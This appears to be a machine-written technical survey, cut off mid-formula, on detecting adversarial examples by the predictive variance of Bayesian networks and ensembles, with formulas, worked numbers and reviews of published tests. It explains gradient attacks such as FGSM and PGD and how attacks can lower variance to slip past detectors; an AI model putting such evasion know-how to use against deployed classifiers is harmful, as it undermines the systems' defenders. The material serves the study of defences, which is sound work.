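# Detecting adversarial examples by predictive variance, and why the signal weakens in deeper networks

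## Adversarial examples and the variance of a model's predictions

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually an image, and a change to its pixels that a person would hardly notice can turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect, and showed that the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. The problem is still open, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes even the most robust image classifiers as far less robust to such changes than human vision.

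One family of defences tries to detect altered inputs without changing the classifier. These defences measure how much the prediction varies across the models that remain plausible after training, and reject the input if the variation is too high. They judge this with either a fixed cut-off or a second classifier trained on the uncertainty scores. Calculations on Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model defined below, suggest that this signal weakens as a model gains layers.

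### Budgets and attacks

Suppose a classifier gives class $c$ the probability $p(c \mid x)$ on an input $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$. A change $\delta$ produces an adversarial example when

$$\arg\max_c \, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change. Without a limit, painting a dog over a cat to make a classifier answer "dog" would count as an adversarial example. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the most common choice, $L_\infty$, takes the largest change to any single pixel. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual $L_\infty$ budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1, which are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.1 for the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small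 colour photographs in ten classes. Changes of 0.3 are easy to see, but the digits stay legible.

Two attacks recur in almost every test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training computes how the loss $L$, a measure of error, changes with the network's weights; FGSM computes how it changes with the pixels, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

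$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. That is one gradient and one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

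Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection onto $S$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. PGD is much stronger than FGSM, so success against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

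### Why one confidence score is not enough

Low confidence is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer, because models often give wrong answers with high confidence. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also gave a network of this kind 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those images. A classifier's last layer turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, and a single large score is enough to produce a confident answer, whether or not the training data contained anything similar to the input.

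Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a single probability of 0.5 can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and more data will not reduce it. For example, a scrawled digit may be halfway between a 1 and a 7, in which case an even split is the best answer any model could give. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. It can arise when the input resembles nothing in the training set, so that the data do not settle what the model should output there.

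Telling them apart takes more than one model. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics assigns each setting $\omega$ a probability given the data $D$, the posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$, and predicts with the weighted average

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega .$$

Plausible models give similar predictions near the training data because they must all fit that data, but they can differ elsewhere. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice one draws a limited number of models and compares their predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the main ways of obtaining these models. These methods differ a good deal in the computation they require and the quality of their results.

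Monte Carlo dropout takes the least compute of these methods. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. If it is left on after training, repeated runs of the same input each use a slightly different network. These networks all share one set of weights, though, and the variance of their predictions tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

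A deep ensemble consists of separate networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting weights. The networks usually converge to different solutions. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of networks. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks.

Variational inference approximates the posterior over a model's weights with a simpler distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, fitted as closely as possible. One then samples weights from this distribution. The usual versions double the number of parameters to learn. They also concentrate around a single solution, so they miss much of the disagreement that an ensemble captures. Monte Carlo dropout is formally a special case of variational inference.

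Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates physical motion through the space of weights so that its samples approach the true posterior. Researchers treat it as the gold standard for small networks. According to Feng and colleagues, it is limited in practice to models with a few hundred thousand parameters.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined without weights. A mean and a kernel determine the distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance of the outputs at any two inputs. In regression, a formula gives the exact predictive variance at any input, without sampling. A Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide, so theorists use Gaussian processes as a stand-in for networks whose posterior they cannot compute.

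### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Suppose $T$ sampled models each give probabilities for $C$ classes. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that model $i$ gives class $j$, and $\bar p_j$ for the average over models. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare three scores that one can compute from these numbers. The predictive variance is

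$$V = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{i,\,j} (p_{ij} - \bar p_j)^2 ,$$

with the sum running over every model and every class.

The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction,

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_j \bar p_j \log \bar p_j ,$$

and the mutual information between the label and the choice of model is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} H[p_i] .$$

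Rearranging the last formula shows that predictive entropy, the total uncertainty, is the sum of two parts. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part.

An example with two classes and four models is enough to show the difference. The table gives each model's probability for the first class, with entropies in bits.

| Four predictions | Variance | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single models | Mutual information |
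|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

In the top row every model is undecided, and they all agree on that. In the middle row every model is certain and they contradict each other. The averaged prediction is 0.5 both times, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish an ambiguous digit from an input on which the models conflict. Variance and mutual information can. (Some authors add up the variances over classes where Smith and Gal average them. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, do so, which would make the middle row 0.5. A cut-off chosen under one convention is useless under the other.)

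Variance has a split of its own, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts in preference to the entropy version. For each class,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

with the aleatoric part first on the right and the epistemic part after it. The total is 0.25 in both the top and the middle row; it is all aleatoric in one and all epistemic in the other.

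The two epistemic scores, mutual information and variance, usually rise and fall together. Smith and Gal showed that variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which would explain why variance, the simpler score, had worked about as well. The scores differ most for improbable classes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) expands mutual information around the average prediction, which divides each class's variance by that class's average probability. The same variance therefore counts fifty times as much for a class at 0.01 as for one at 0.5.

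Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, and variance can never exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. If an attack drives the averaged prediction for the wrong class to 0.99 in a two-class problem, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so mutual information is at most 0.08 bits and variance is at most 0.0099, however the individual models' predictions vary. An attacker who aims only for a confident mistake therefore also limits the detector's signal.

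Sampling only a few models also limits the uncertainty scores. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of sampled models, whichever is smaller. With two classes the limit is 1 bit, so the middle row is at the maximum. The paper also shows that when every model is certain, mutual information can take only a few values, which for four models and two classes are 0, 0.81 and 1 bit. With few samples and confident models, the aleatoric and epistemic scores are therefore not independent. Gillis and Trappenberg add the more basic caution that the split between the two is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another.

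### Do plausible models disagree on adversarial inputs?

The defence rests on the hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie outside the tiny part of the space of all possible images that natural images occupy. On such inputs a model has to extrapolate, and models that agreed on the training data should give different answers. Smith and Gal state the idea in this form, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues take it as their premise.

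The best formal case for detecting adversarial examples by predictive variance is a theorem in Gal and Smith (2018), *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They assume a Bayesian network that is certain and correct on every training point and on every transformed copy that should keep the same label, and whose mutual information exceeds a fixed level everywhere outside small balls around those points. The network then labels inputs inside the balls correctly. Outside them, entropy is at least as high as mutual information, so the network cannot predict any class confidently, and their definition of an adversarial example excludes unconfident mistakes. The argument is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed conditions, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that any such network exists.

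They looked for an approximation to one using artificial digit images, built so that they could calculate each image's probability. As FGSM altered the images, their probability fell, and the mutual information estimated with HMC was higher for less probable images. An iterative relative of PGD with a budget of 0.2 changed the label on 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the HMC network. Random noise of the same size changed 23% for the HMC network. This result is weaker support than it seems, because each gradient in the attack came from a single freshly drawn network. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the averaged prediction instead, and later used that method to break HMC networks on ordinary MNIST.

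More recent support comes from *GeoDetect* (2026), which examines CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared vector space. Attacked images had unusually large components in directions where clean images have very small ones. This is evidence about where attacked images lie in that space, but the defence also needs several plausible models to disagree there, which this result does not establish.

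The rival view is that adversarial inputs can lie where models agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for one network and tested a much simpler classifier on them. When both were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a change of $\varepsilon$ per input can shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is large. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them.

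Adversarial inputs can also lie within the data distribution. Gal and Smith discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues with two classes that were concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. An attack confined to the spheres still found errors in a network trained on 50 million points. Gal and Smith reply that a network with built-in rotational symmetry would not have made these errors. That is a fair answer for spheres, but nobody can list all the symmetries of photographs.

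A single network can also be confident about inputs far from the data. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. They found it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for the natural images of a class. Such a network is confident about nearly every kind of noise. Several such networks might still confidently predict different classes for the same input, which would make the variance high, but that has to be measured.

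Even if the hypothesis holds for the true posterior, an approximation can miss the disagreement. Gal and Smith found "holes" in dropout uncertainty on MNIST, which are places far from the training data where dropout gave a mutual information of zero and HMC did not. They used these holes to build an attack that needs no gradients, and an ensemble of dropout networks removed only some of the holes.

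### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, such as the predictive variance, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, and plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

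AUROC, the area under this curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose three clean images have variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and three adversarial images have variances of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A cut-off of 0.08 catches two of the three adversarial images and wrongly rejects one of the three clean ones. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that adversarial inputs tend to have less variance than clean ones, so the detector mostly rejects the wrong images.

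AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that no one would use. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will reject 90 adversarial inputs and 4,995 clean ones out of 100,000. For a working system, the detection rate at a low false positive rate is more informative than AUROC.

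## How thresholds and trained detectors are built on variance

A threshold detector works in four steps:

1. Draw $T$ models from the approximate posterior and run the input through each. Published detectors use anything from 5 to 100.
2. Compute the predictive variance of the $T$ outputs.
3. Compute the same variance for a set of clean inputs, and choose a cut-off that only a small share of them exceed. The defender does this once, in advance.
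4. Reject the new input if its variance exceeds the cut-off. Otherwise accept the classifier's answer.

The clean inputs in step 3 must not have been used in training. Plausible models agree more on training images than on new ones, so a cut-off taken from training images would be too low. The number of models must also be the same when setting the cut-off and running the detector. On average, the $1/T$ variance formula gives $(T-1)/T$ of the true variance, which is 98% for 50 models and 80% for five, so a cut-off set with 50 models is too high for a detector that runs with five.

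Sheikholeslami and colleagues write the rule as a hypothesis test on the variance $U(x)$, with cut-off $\tau$:

$$H_0:\ x = x_{\text{clean}} \ \text{ if } U(x) \le \tau, \qquad H_1:\ x = x_{\text{clean}} + \delta \ \text{ if } U(x) > \tau .$$

A threshold detector labels an input adversarial if its predictive variance is above a set value, and clean otherwise. Defenders have plenty of clean inputs, so they can choose the threshold in advance to give a particular false positive rate. They cannot set the detection rate the same way, because it depends on an attack they have not seen. The test also cannot distinguish an attack from an unusual but unaltered photograph, since either may make the models disagree and so raise the variance.

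Sheikholeslami and colleagues' own detector changes step 1. Ordinary dropout switches off every unit in a layer with the same probability. The researchers instead choose the probabilities separately for each input to minimize its variance, then compare that minimum with the cut-off. They expect the variance to shrink more for clean images than for attacked ones, so that fewer clean images exceed the cut-off. They have no proof of this and rely on experiments.

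### Setting the cut-off

Suppose a defender has the variances of $n$ held-out clean images and wants to reject at most a share $\alpha$ of clean inputs. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to any score, gives the exact cut-off. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) states it as the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest calibration score, here a variance. The more obvious cut-off, the value that a share $\alpha$ of the sample exceeds, is nearly right.

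For 1,000 clean images and a 5% target, the threshold is the 951st smallest variance. If the next clean image comes from the same source as those 1,000, its variance is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. Fifty of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is 50/1,001, just under 5%. With the 950th smallest variance as the threshold, the chance would be 51/1,001, just over 5%. This argument uses only ranks, so the shape of the distribution does not matter.

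This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a defender has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far the false positive rate can be from its target with a single set. With a 10% target and 100 calibration points, the actual rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%, about 5.5% according to the formula for the rate. With 1,600 points, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely.

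Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule, which bounds the chance of such bad luck. It takes the smallest rank $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{\,n-i} \le \delta ,$$

and the true false positive rate then exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 100 clean images, a 10% target and $\delta = 5\%$, this is the 96th smallest score, where the conformal rule takes the 91st. The higher cut-off misses more attacks. The rule also implies a minimum sample, because even the largest score qualifies only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, a 5% target needs at least 59 clean images and a 0.1% target needs 2,995.

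Both rules assume that future clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. A new camera could raise the predictive variance on clean images and void the guarantee.

### How many flags are right

A 5% false positive rate is too high even if attacks are ten times as common as in the earlier example of one input in a thousand. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector again catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean inputs. It then flags 90 of the 100 adversarial inputs and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

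In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Catching every attack would raise the 15% to only 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%, with about ten false flags instead of 495, which is why the 2,995 calibration images matter in practice.

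Some current detectors work in this range, but they don't use predictive variance. Wan and Yang's detector uses CLIP's hidden layers. On images attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 3/255, it caught 99.97% of successful attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images. The strongest rival method caught 95.56% and flagged 89. If 1% of inputs were adversarial, about 97% of the first detector's flags would be correct, compared with 92% of the second's. The attacks were fixed and targeted only the classifier.

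### Rejecting scores that are too low as well as too high

A cut-off that flags only high variance accepts every input with unusually low variance. For a spoken-digit recogniser, *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the scores of 1,000 held-out clean recordings. A new recording counts as an attack if its score is improbably high or low under that Gaussian. The method needs no adversarial examples, and the paper applies it separately to variance, entropy, mutual information and a fourth score that compares successive models' predictions.

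A Gaussian threshold requires the clean scores to be roughly bell-shaped, and variance often is not. Variance cannot fall below zero, and if most clean inputs have a variance near zero and a few have a large one, the fitted curve misjudges the upper tail. Suppose clean variances follow an exponential distribution. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, with upper and lower limits set to reject 0.1% of clean inputs, would then reject about 1.4% of them. Its lower limit would be negative, so the detector would never reject a low score. Setting the limits at quantiles of the actual clean scores avoids both problems.

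In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues built a two-sided detection rule on a Gaussian process. In two-class problems, a Gaussian process predicts the mean and variance of a hidden quantity, which a squashing function turns into a probability. Their kernel makes the covariance of two outputs fall as the distance between the inputs grows, so the variance is low near the training data and higher elsewhere. They expected attacked inputs to lie further from the training data and so have higher variance. They computed the interval that should hold 95% of the variances of clean test inputs, did the same for the means, and rejected any input whose variance or mean fell outside its interval. They presented the rule as a first step and did not tune it.

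The rule did well on only one of four tasks, spam filtering, and only against large changes. The Gaussian process classified 92.7% of clean emails correctly, and the rule wrongly rejected 8.1% of them. A version of FGSM adapted to Gaussian processes, with a step of 0.2, cut the accuracy to 35%, and the rule rejected every altered email. With a step of 0.01, accuracy fell to 60.6%, but the rule rejected only 3.6% of the altered emails, a smaller share than of the clean ones. These smaller changes could fool the classifier without moving the variance out of its usual range.

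When the task was telling a handwritten 1 from a 9, the rule rejected all altered digits at a step of 0.4 but only 9% at 0.1, about the same as for clean digits. It failed on telling a 3 from an 8, where a step of 0.4 reduced accuracy to 50.4% and the rule rejected nothing. On malicious PDF files, it rejected 11% of unaltered files and none of those altered with a step of 0.1 or more. The PDF result is less bad than it looks, because Grosse and colleagues counted all altered inputs, and the model still classified the great majority of the altered PDF files correctly.

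The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that searches for the smallest change in ordinary (Euclidean) distance got past the rule on all three tasks where Grosse and colleagues ran it. The rule rejected at most 0.2% of the attack's outputs, many of which fooled the Gaussian process. Its accuracy was between 53% and 62% on outputs made against a network trained to imitate a Gaussian process model. Grosse and colleagues suggest a connection with the kernel, which also uses Euclidean distance. An attack that keeps this distance small keeps the altered input close to the original by the kernel's measure, so the variance should rise little.

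The calibration was also imprecise. If both intervals had been exact quantiles, the rule would have rejected between 5% and 10% of clean inputs, but the actual rates ranged from 0.4% for the 3s and 8s to 11% for the PDF files.

### Training a second classifier on the scores

In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) describe defences of this kind as a "meta-learning problem" of telling low-variance from high-variance inputs. Meta-learning here means training a second classifier on the uncertainty scores of the first, rather than the usual machine-learning sense of learning how to learn new tasks. They cite Grosse and colleagues as an example, although that method uses a pair of fixed intervals and no second classifier. Cardelli and colleagues also note that results have been mixed, since an adaptive attack can find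 adversarial examples with low uncertainty.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) combined dropout variance with a second score because they thought variance alone would miss some attacks. Like Smith and Gal, they assume that adversarial images lie apart from natural ones. If an altered image is far from all genuine images of the class the network wrongly assigns to it, a measure of distance will expose it. If it is close to those images but also close to the boundary between two classes, its variance should be high. They concede that an image close to the wrong class and far from any boundary is hard to detect.

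The distance measure is a kernel density estimate. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the network's last hidden layer, $t$ the class it predicts, and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The score is

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image with similar activations adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with distant activations adds almost 0. ("Kernel" here means this weighting function, not the covariance function of a Gaussian process.) The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance, and it needs tuning for each dataset. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), which rebuilt the detector, used 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

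To measure the variance, Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network 50 times with a dropout rate of one half. They altered correctly classified images with four attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and a version of Carlini–Wagner that changes few pixels. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps within the budget, much like PGD. One version of BIM stopped at the first wrong answer, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. JSMA makes large changes to a few influential pixels. They also made noisy copies, with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones, and counted these and the clean images as negatives, so a detector that responded to any disturbance would do badly.

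The second classifier is a logistic regression. After rescaling both scores to mean zero and standard deviation one, it computes

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 z_{\text{variance}} + w_2 z_{\text{density}})}} ,$$

so training has only three numbers to fit. The AUROC over all attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This is the range of 85 to 93% that the paper reports. The combined detector did better than either score alone.

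The results for each attack on CIFAR-10 are more informative. The middle columns give the share of images whose variance rose and the share whose density fell after the attack.

| Attack | Variance rose | Density fell | AUROC, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at first error | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
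| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The longer version of BIM lowered the variance of 96% of the images or left it unchanged, so a one-sided variance threshold would do worse than chance against it. The attack had moved the images so far into the wrong class that switching off half the units hardly changed the prediction. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) similarly reports that dropout uncertainty rises with attack strength only within a "low confidence window", where the perturbation is just starting to alter the prediction.

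Feinman and colleagues call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm" and criticise an earlier detector for having to train on generated adversarial examples. Their two scores can be computed without any attack, but the logistic regression learned its weights from the same four attacks that were used in the test. The reported AUROC is therefore evidence only about attacks seen in training.

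Second classifiers of this kind are still in use. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studies attacks that alter questions before they reach a language model so that it gets facts wrong. It trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to recognise the resulting answers from their entropy, token probability and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model). It trains each forest on 2,500 attacked and 2,500 clean samples. The scores are averages over ten generated answers, so each check requires ten runs of the model.

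### Attacks that were absent from training

The best test of a trained detector is an attack that was not in its training set. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* trained a logistic regression on dropout variance alone, using a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, then tested it on other attacks. The AUROC was 0.71 on the training attack, 0.82 on BIM stopped at the first error, 0.87 on JSMA and 0.91 on Carlini–Wagner. On BIM with 50 steps it was 0.03, which means the detector rated nearly every attacked image as less likely to be adversarial than nearly every clean one.

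The AUROC on the long BIM attack was 97.32% when the training set contained that attack and 2.65% when it contained the one-step attack instead. These figures add up to almost exactly 100% because a logistic regression on a single score can learn only a direction and a cut-off, and AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. Training on the one-step attack gave variance a positive weight, and training on the long BIM attack gave it a negative one. The adversarial training data contributed only this sign to the ranking, and the right sign differs from attack to attack.

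A second score does not reliably solve this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, combined kernel density with the network's highest class probability, in place of dropout variance. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC on BIM was 0.97 when it was trained on BIM and 0.03 when it was trained on FGSM. With a ResNet, the same change in training lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.16. But with the DenseNet on SVHN, the AUROC on BIM was about 0.83 whichever attack the detector was trained on, and on CIFAR-10, training on FGSM instead made little difference for two other attacks.

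The designs differ mainly in where their assumptions about the attack come in.

| Design | Data needed | Assumption about attacks | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided variance cut-off | Clean held-out inputs | They raise the variance | Misses any attack that leaves variance the same or lowers it |
| Interval or fitted Gaussian | Clean held-out inputs | They move the score out of its usual range | Misses any attack that stays within the range |
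| Logistic regression on variance and density | Clean, noisy and adversarial inputs | They move the scores the way the training attacks did | Often carries over, but can fall far below chance |

All three judge one input at a time, whereas *USAD* (2026) compares the variance of a whole batch with that of clean data.

Tuning can make even the first two rows depend on the attack, though they appear independent of it. In their main tests, Sheikholeslami and colleagues chose the dropout rate and the layers to sample from separately for each attack. On photographs of cats and dogs, the chosen rate for ordinary dropout was 0.3 against a weak FGSM attack and 0.6 against a BIM attack of the same size. A defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot do this, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test, using a single setting against a mixture of all their attacks.

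## Tests against attacks that ignore the detector

A fixed attack targets the classifier and ignores the detector. A detector that fails against a fixed attack is unlikely to work against an attacker who knows about the detector, so most tests start with fixed attacks. These tests measure whether altered inputs score differently from clean ones when the attacker is not trying to hide the difference.

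### Early tests on handwritten digits

The 2017 tests used MNIST and showed that uncertainty rose under attack, but they did not include a detector. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) trained dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. The usual training objective underestimates uncertainty because it does not penalise an approximate posterior for leaving out plausible weights, so they also tried objectives that reduce this problem. They ran each image through a network ten times and computed the predictive entropy.

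Li and Gal raised the FGSM step size from 0 to 0.5. An ordinary network of the same shape as the dropout networks gave confident wrong answers, for example on a 7 that still looked like a 7 at a step of 0.2. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy kept rising as the step grew. A second attack moved images towards the digit 0 in steps of 0.01. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps, and where they did become confident, the altered image looked like a zero. Li and Gal present this as a result about epistemic uncertainty, but predictive entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so its rise does not prove that the sampled networks disagreed.

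In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017), Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae also measured mutual information, which does isolate disagreement. They attacked four kinds of Bayesian network with FGSM, averaging 100 sampled models for both the prediction and the gradient. Their third score was the variation ratio, the share of sampled models that do not choose the most popular class. If 70 of 100 models predict "4", the ratio is 0.3. All three scores rose with attack strength, and they also rose when the altered images came from a separately trained network.

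Random noise raised the scores in much the same way as the attacks did, although accuracy fell far more slowly for most of the networks. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the networks respond to both kinds of change as a move away from the training data. That fits the hypothesis behind these defences, but it also means that a detector built on such a score would reject harmless noisy images along with the attacks. The link between distance from the training data and uncertainty was also unreliable, since one of the four networks was highly confident on two kinds of meaningless noise whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST.

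Two of the same researchers added colour photographs and computed an AUROC a year later, in *Scalable Multi-Class Bayesian Support Vector Machines for Structured and Unstructured Data* (Wistuba and Rawat, 2018). They put a Bayesian classifier on top of ordinary convolutional layers and scored images by variation ratio. Against FGSM, the AUROC was almost 1 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, detection was poor and got worse as the attack grew stronger, though it stayed above chance. They attribute this to a weak CIFAR-10 classifier that was unsure even about clean images. That may be right, but they did not test a better classifier.

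### Entropy and variance on spoken digits

In the 2020 spoken-digit study, Däubener and colleagues compared the scores directly. Using about 8,000 recordings of digit sequences, they trained four recognisers: an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, a dropout network sampled 100 times and a variational Bayesian network sampled five times. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 units. They then used PGD to alter 1,000 recordings so that the recogniser would output a random digit sequence chosen by the attacker. The table gives the AUROC at attack strengths of 0.05 and 0.02, in that order.

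| Recogniser | Variance | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | none | 0.989 / 0.997 |
| Ensemble | 0.455 / 0.461 | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.990 / 0.996 |
| Dropout | 0.637 / 0.937 | 0.498 / 0.411 | 0.978 / 0.991 |
| Variational | 0.667 / 0.489 | 0.794 / 0.462 | 0.988 / 0.998 |

Entropy worked for every recogniser, including the ordinary network, which is a single model and so has no variance between models to measure. Most of the signal was therefore available from the entropy of a single network's output, and sampling several models added almost nothing to detection. Variance did well in only one of six cases, and its results were inconsistent across attacks. With dropout, it detected the weaker attack much better than the stronger one, but with the variational network it detected the weaker attack less well.

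Oddly, the ensemble's mutual information reached 0.993 while its variance, computed from the same predictions, was below chance. Däubener and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the network chooses among 95 speech states, most of them improbable for any given sound, and mutual information gives much more weight than variance does to disagreement about improbable states. Another is that the detector's fitted Gaussian may have suited the variances badly.

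Because this detector is two-sided, an AUROC below 0.5 means that the variance of attacked recordings was usually closer to the middle of the fitted Gaussian than that of clean recordings, so the attacks looked more normal than the real speech. It does not mean that the attacked recordings had low variance.

### When attacked images have less variance than clean ones

With a one-sided threshold, an AUROC below 0.5 does mean lower scores. Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, found a clear case. They trained the same Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, in two ways. For each training image with label $y$, variational inference maximises the first expression below, and maximum likelihood the second:

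$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p(y \mid x, \theta_s), \qquad \log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)\Big).$$

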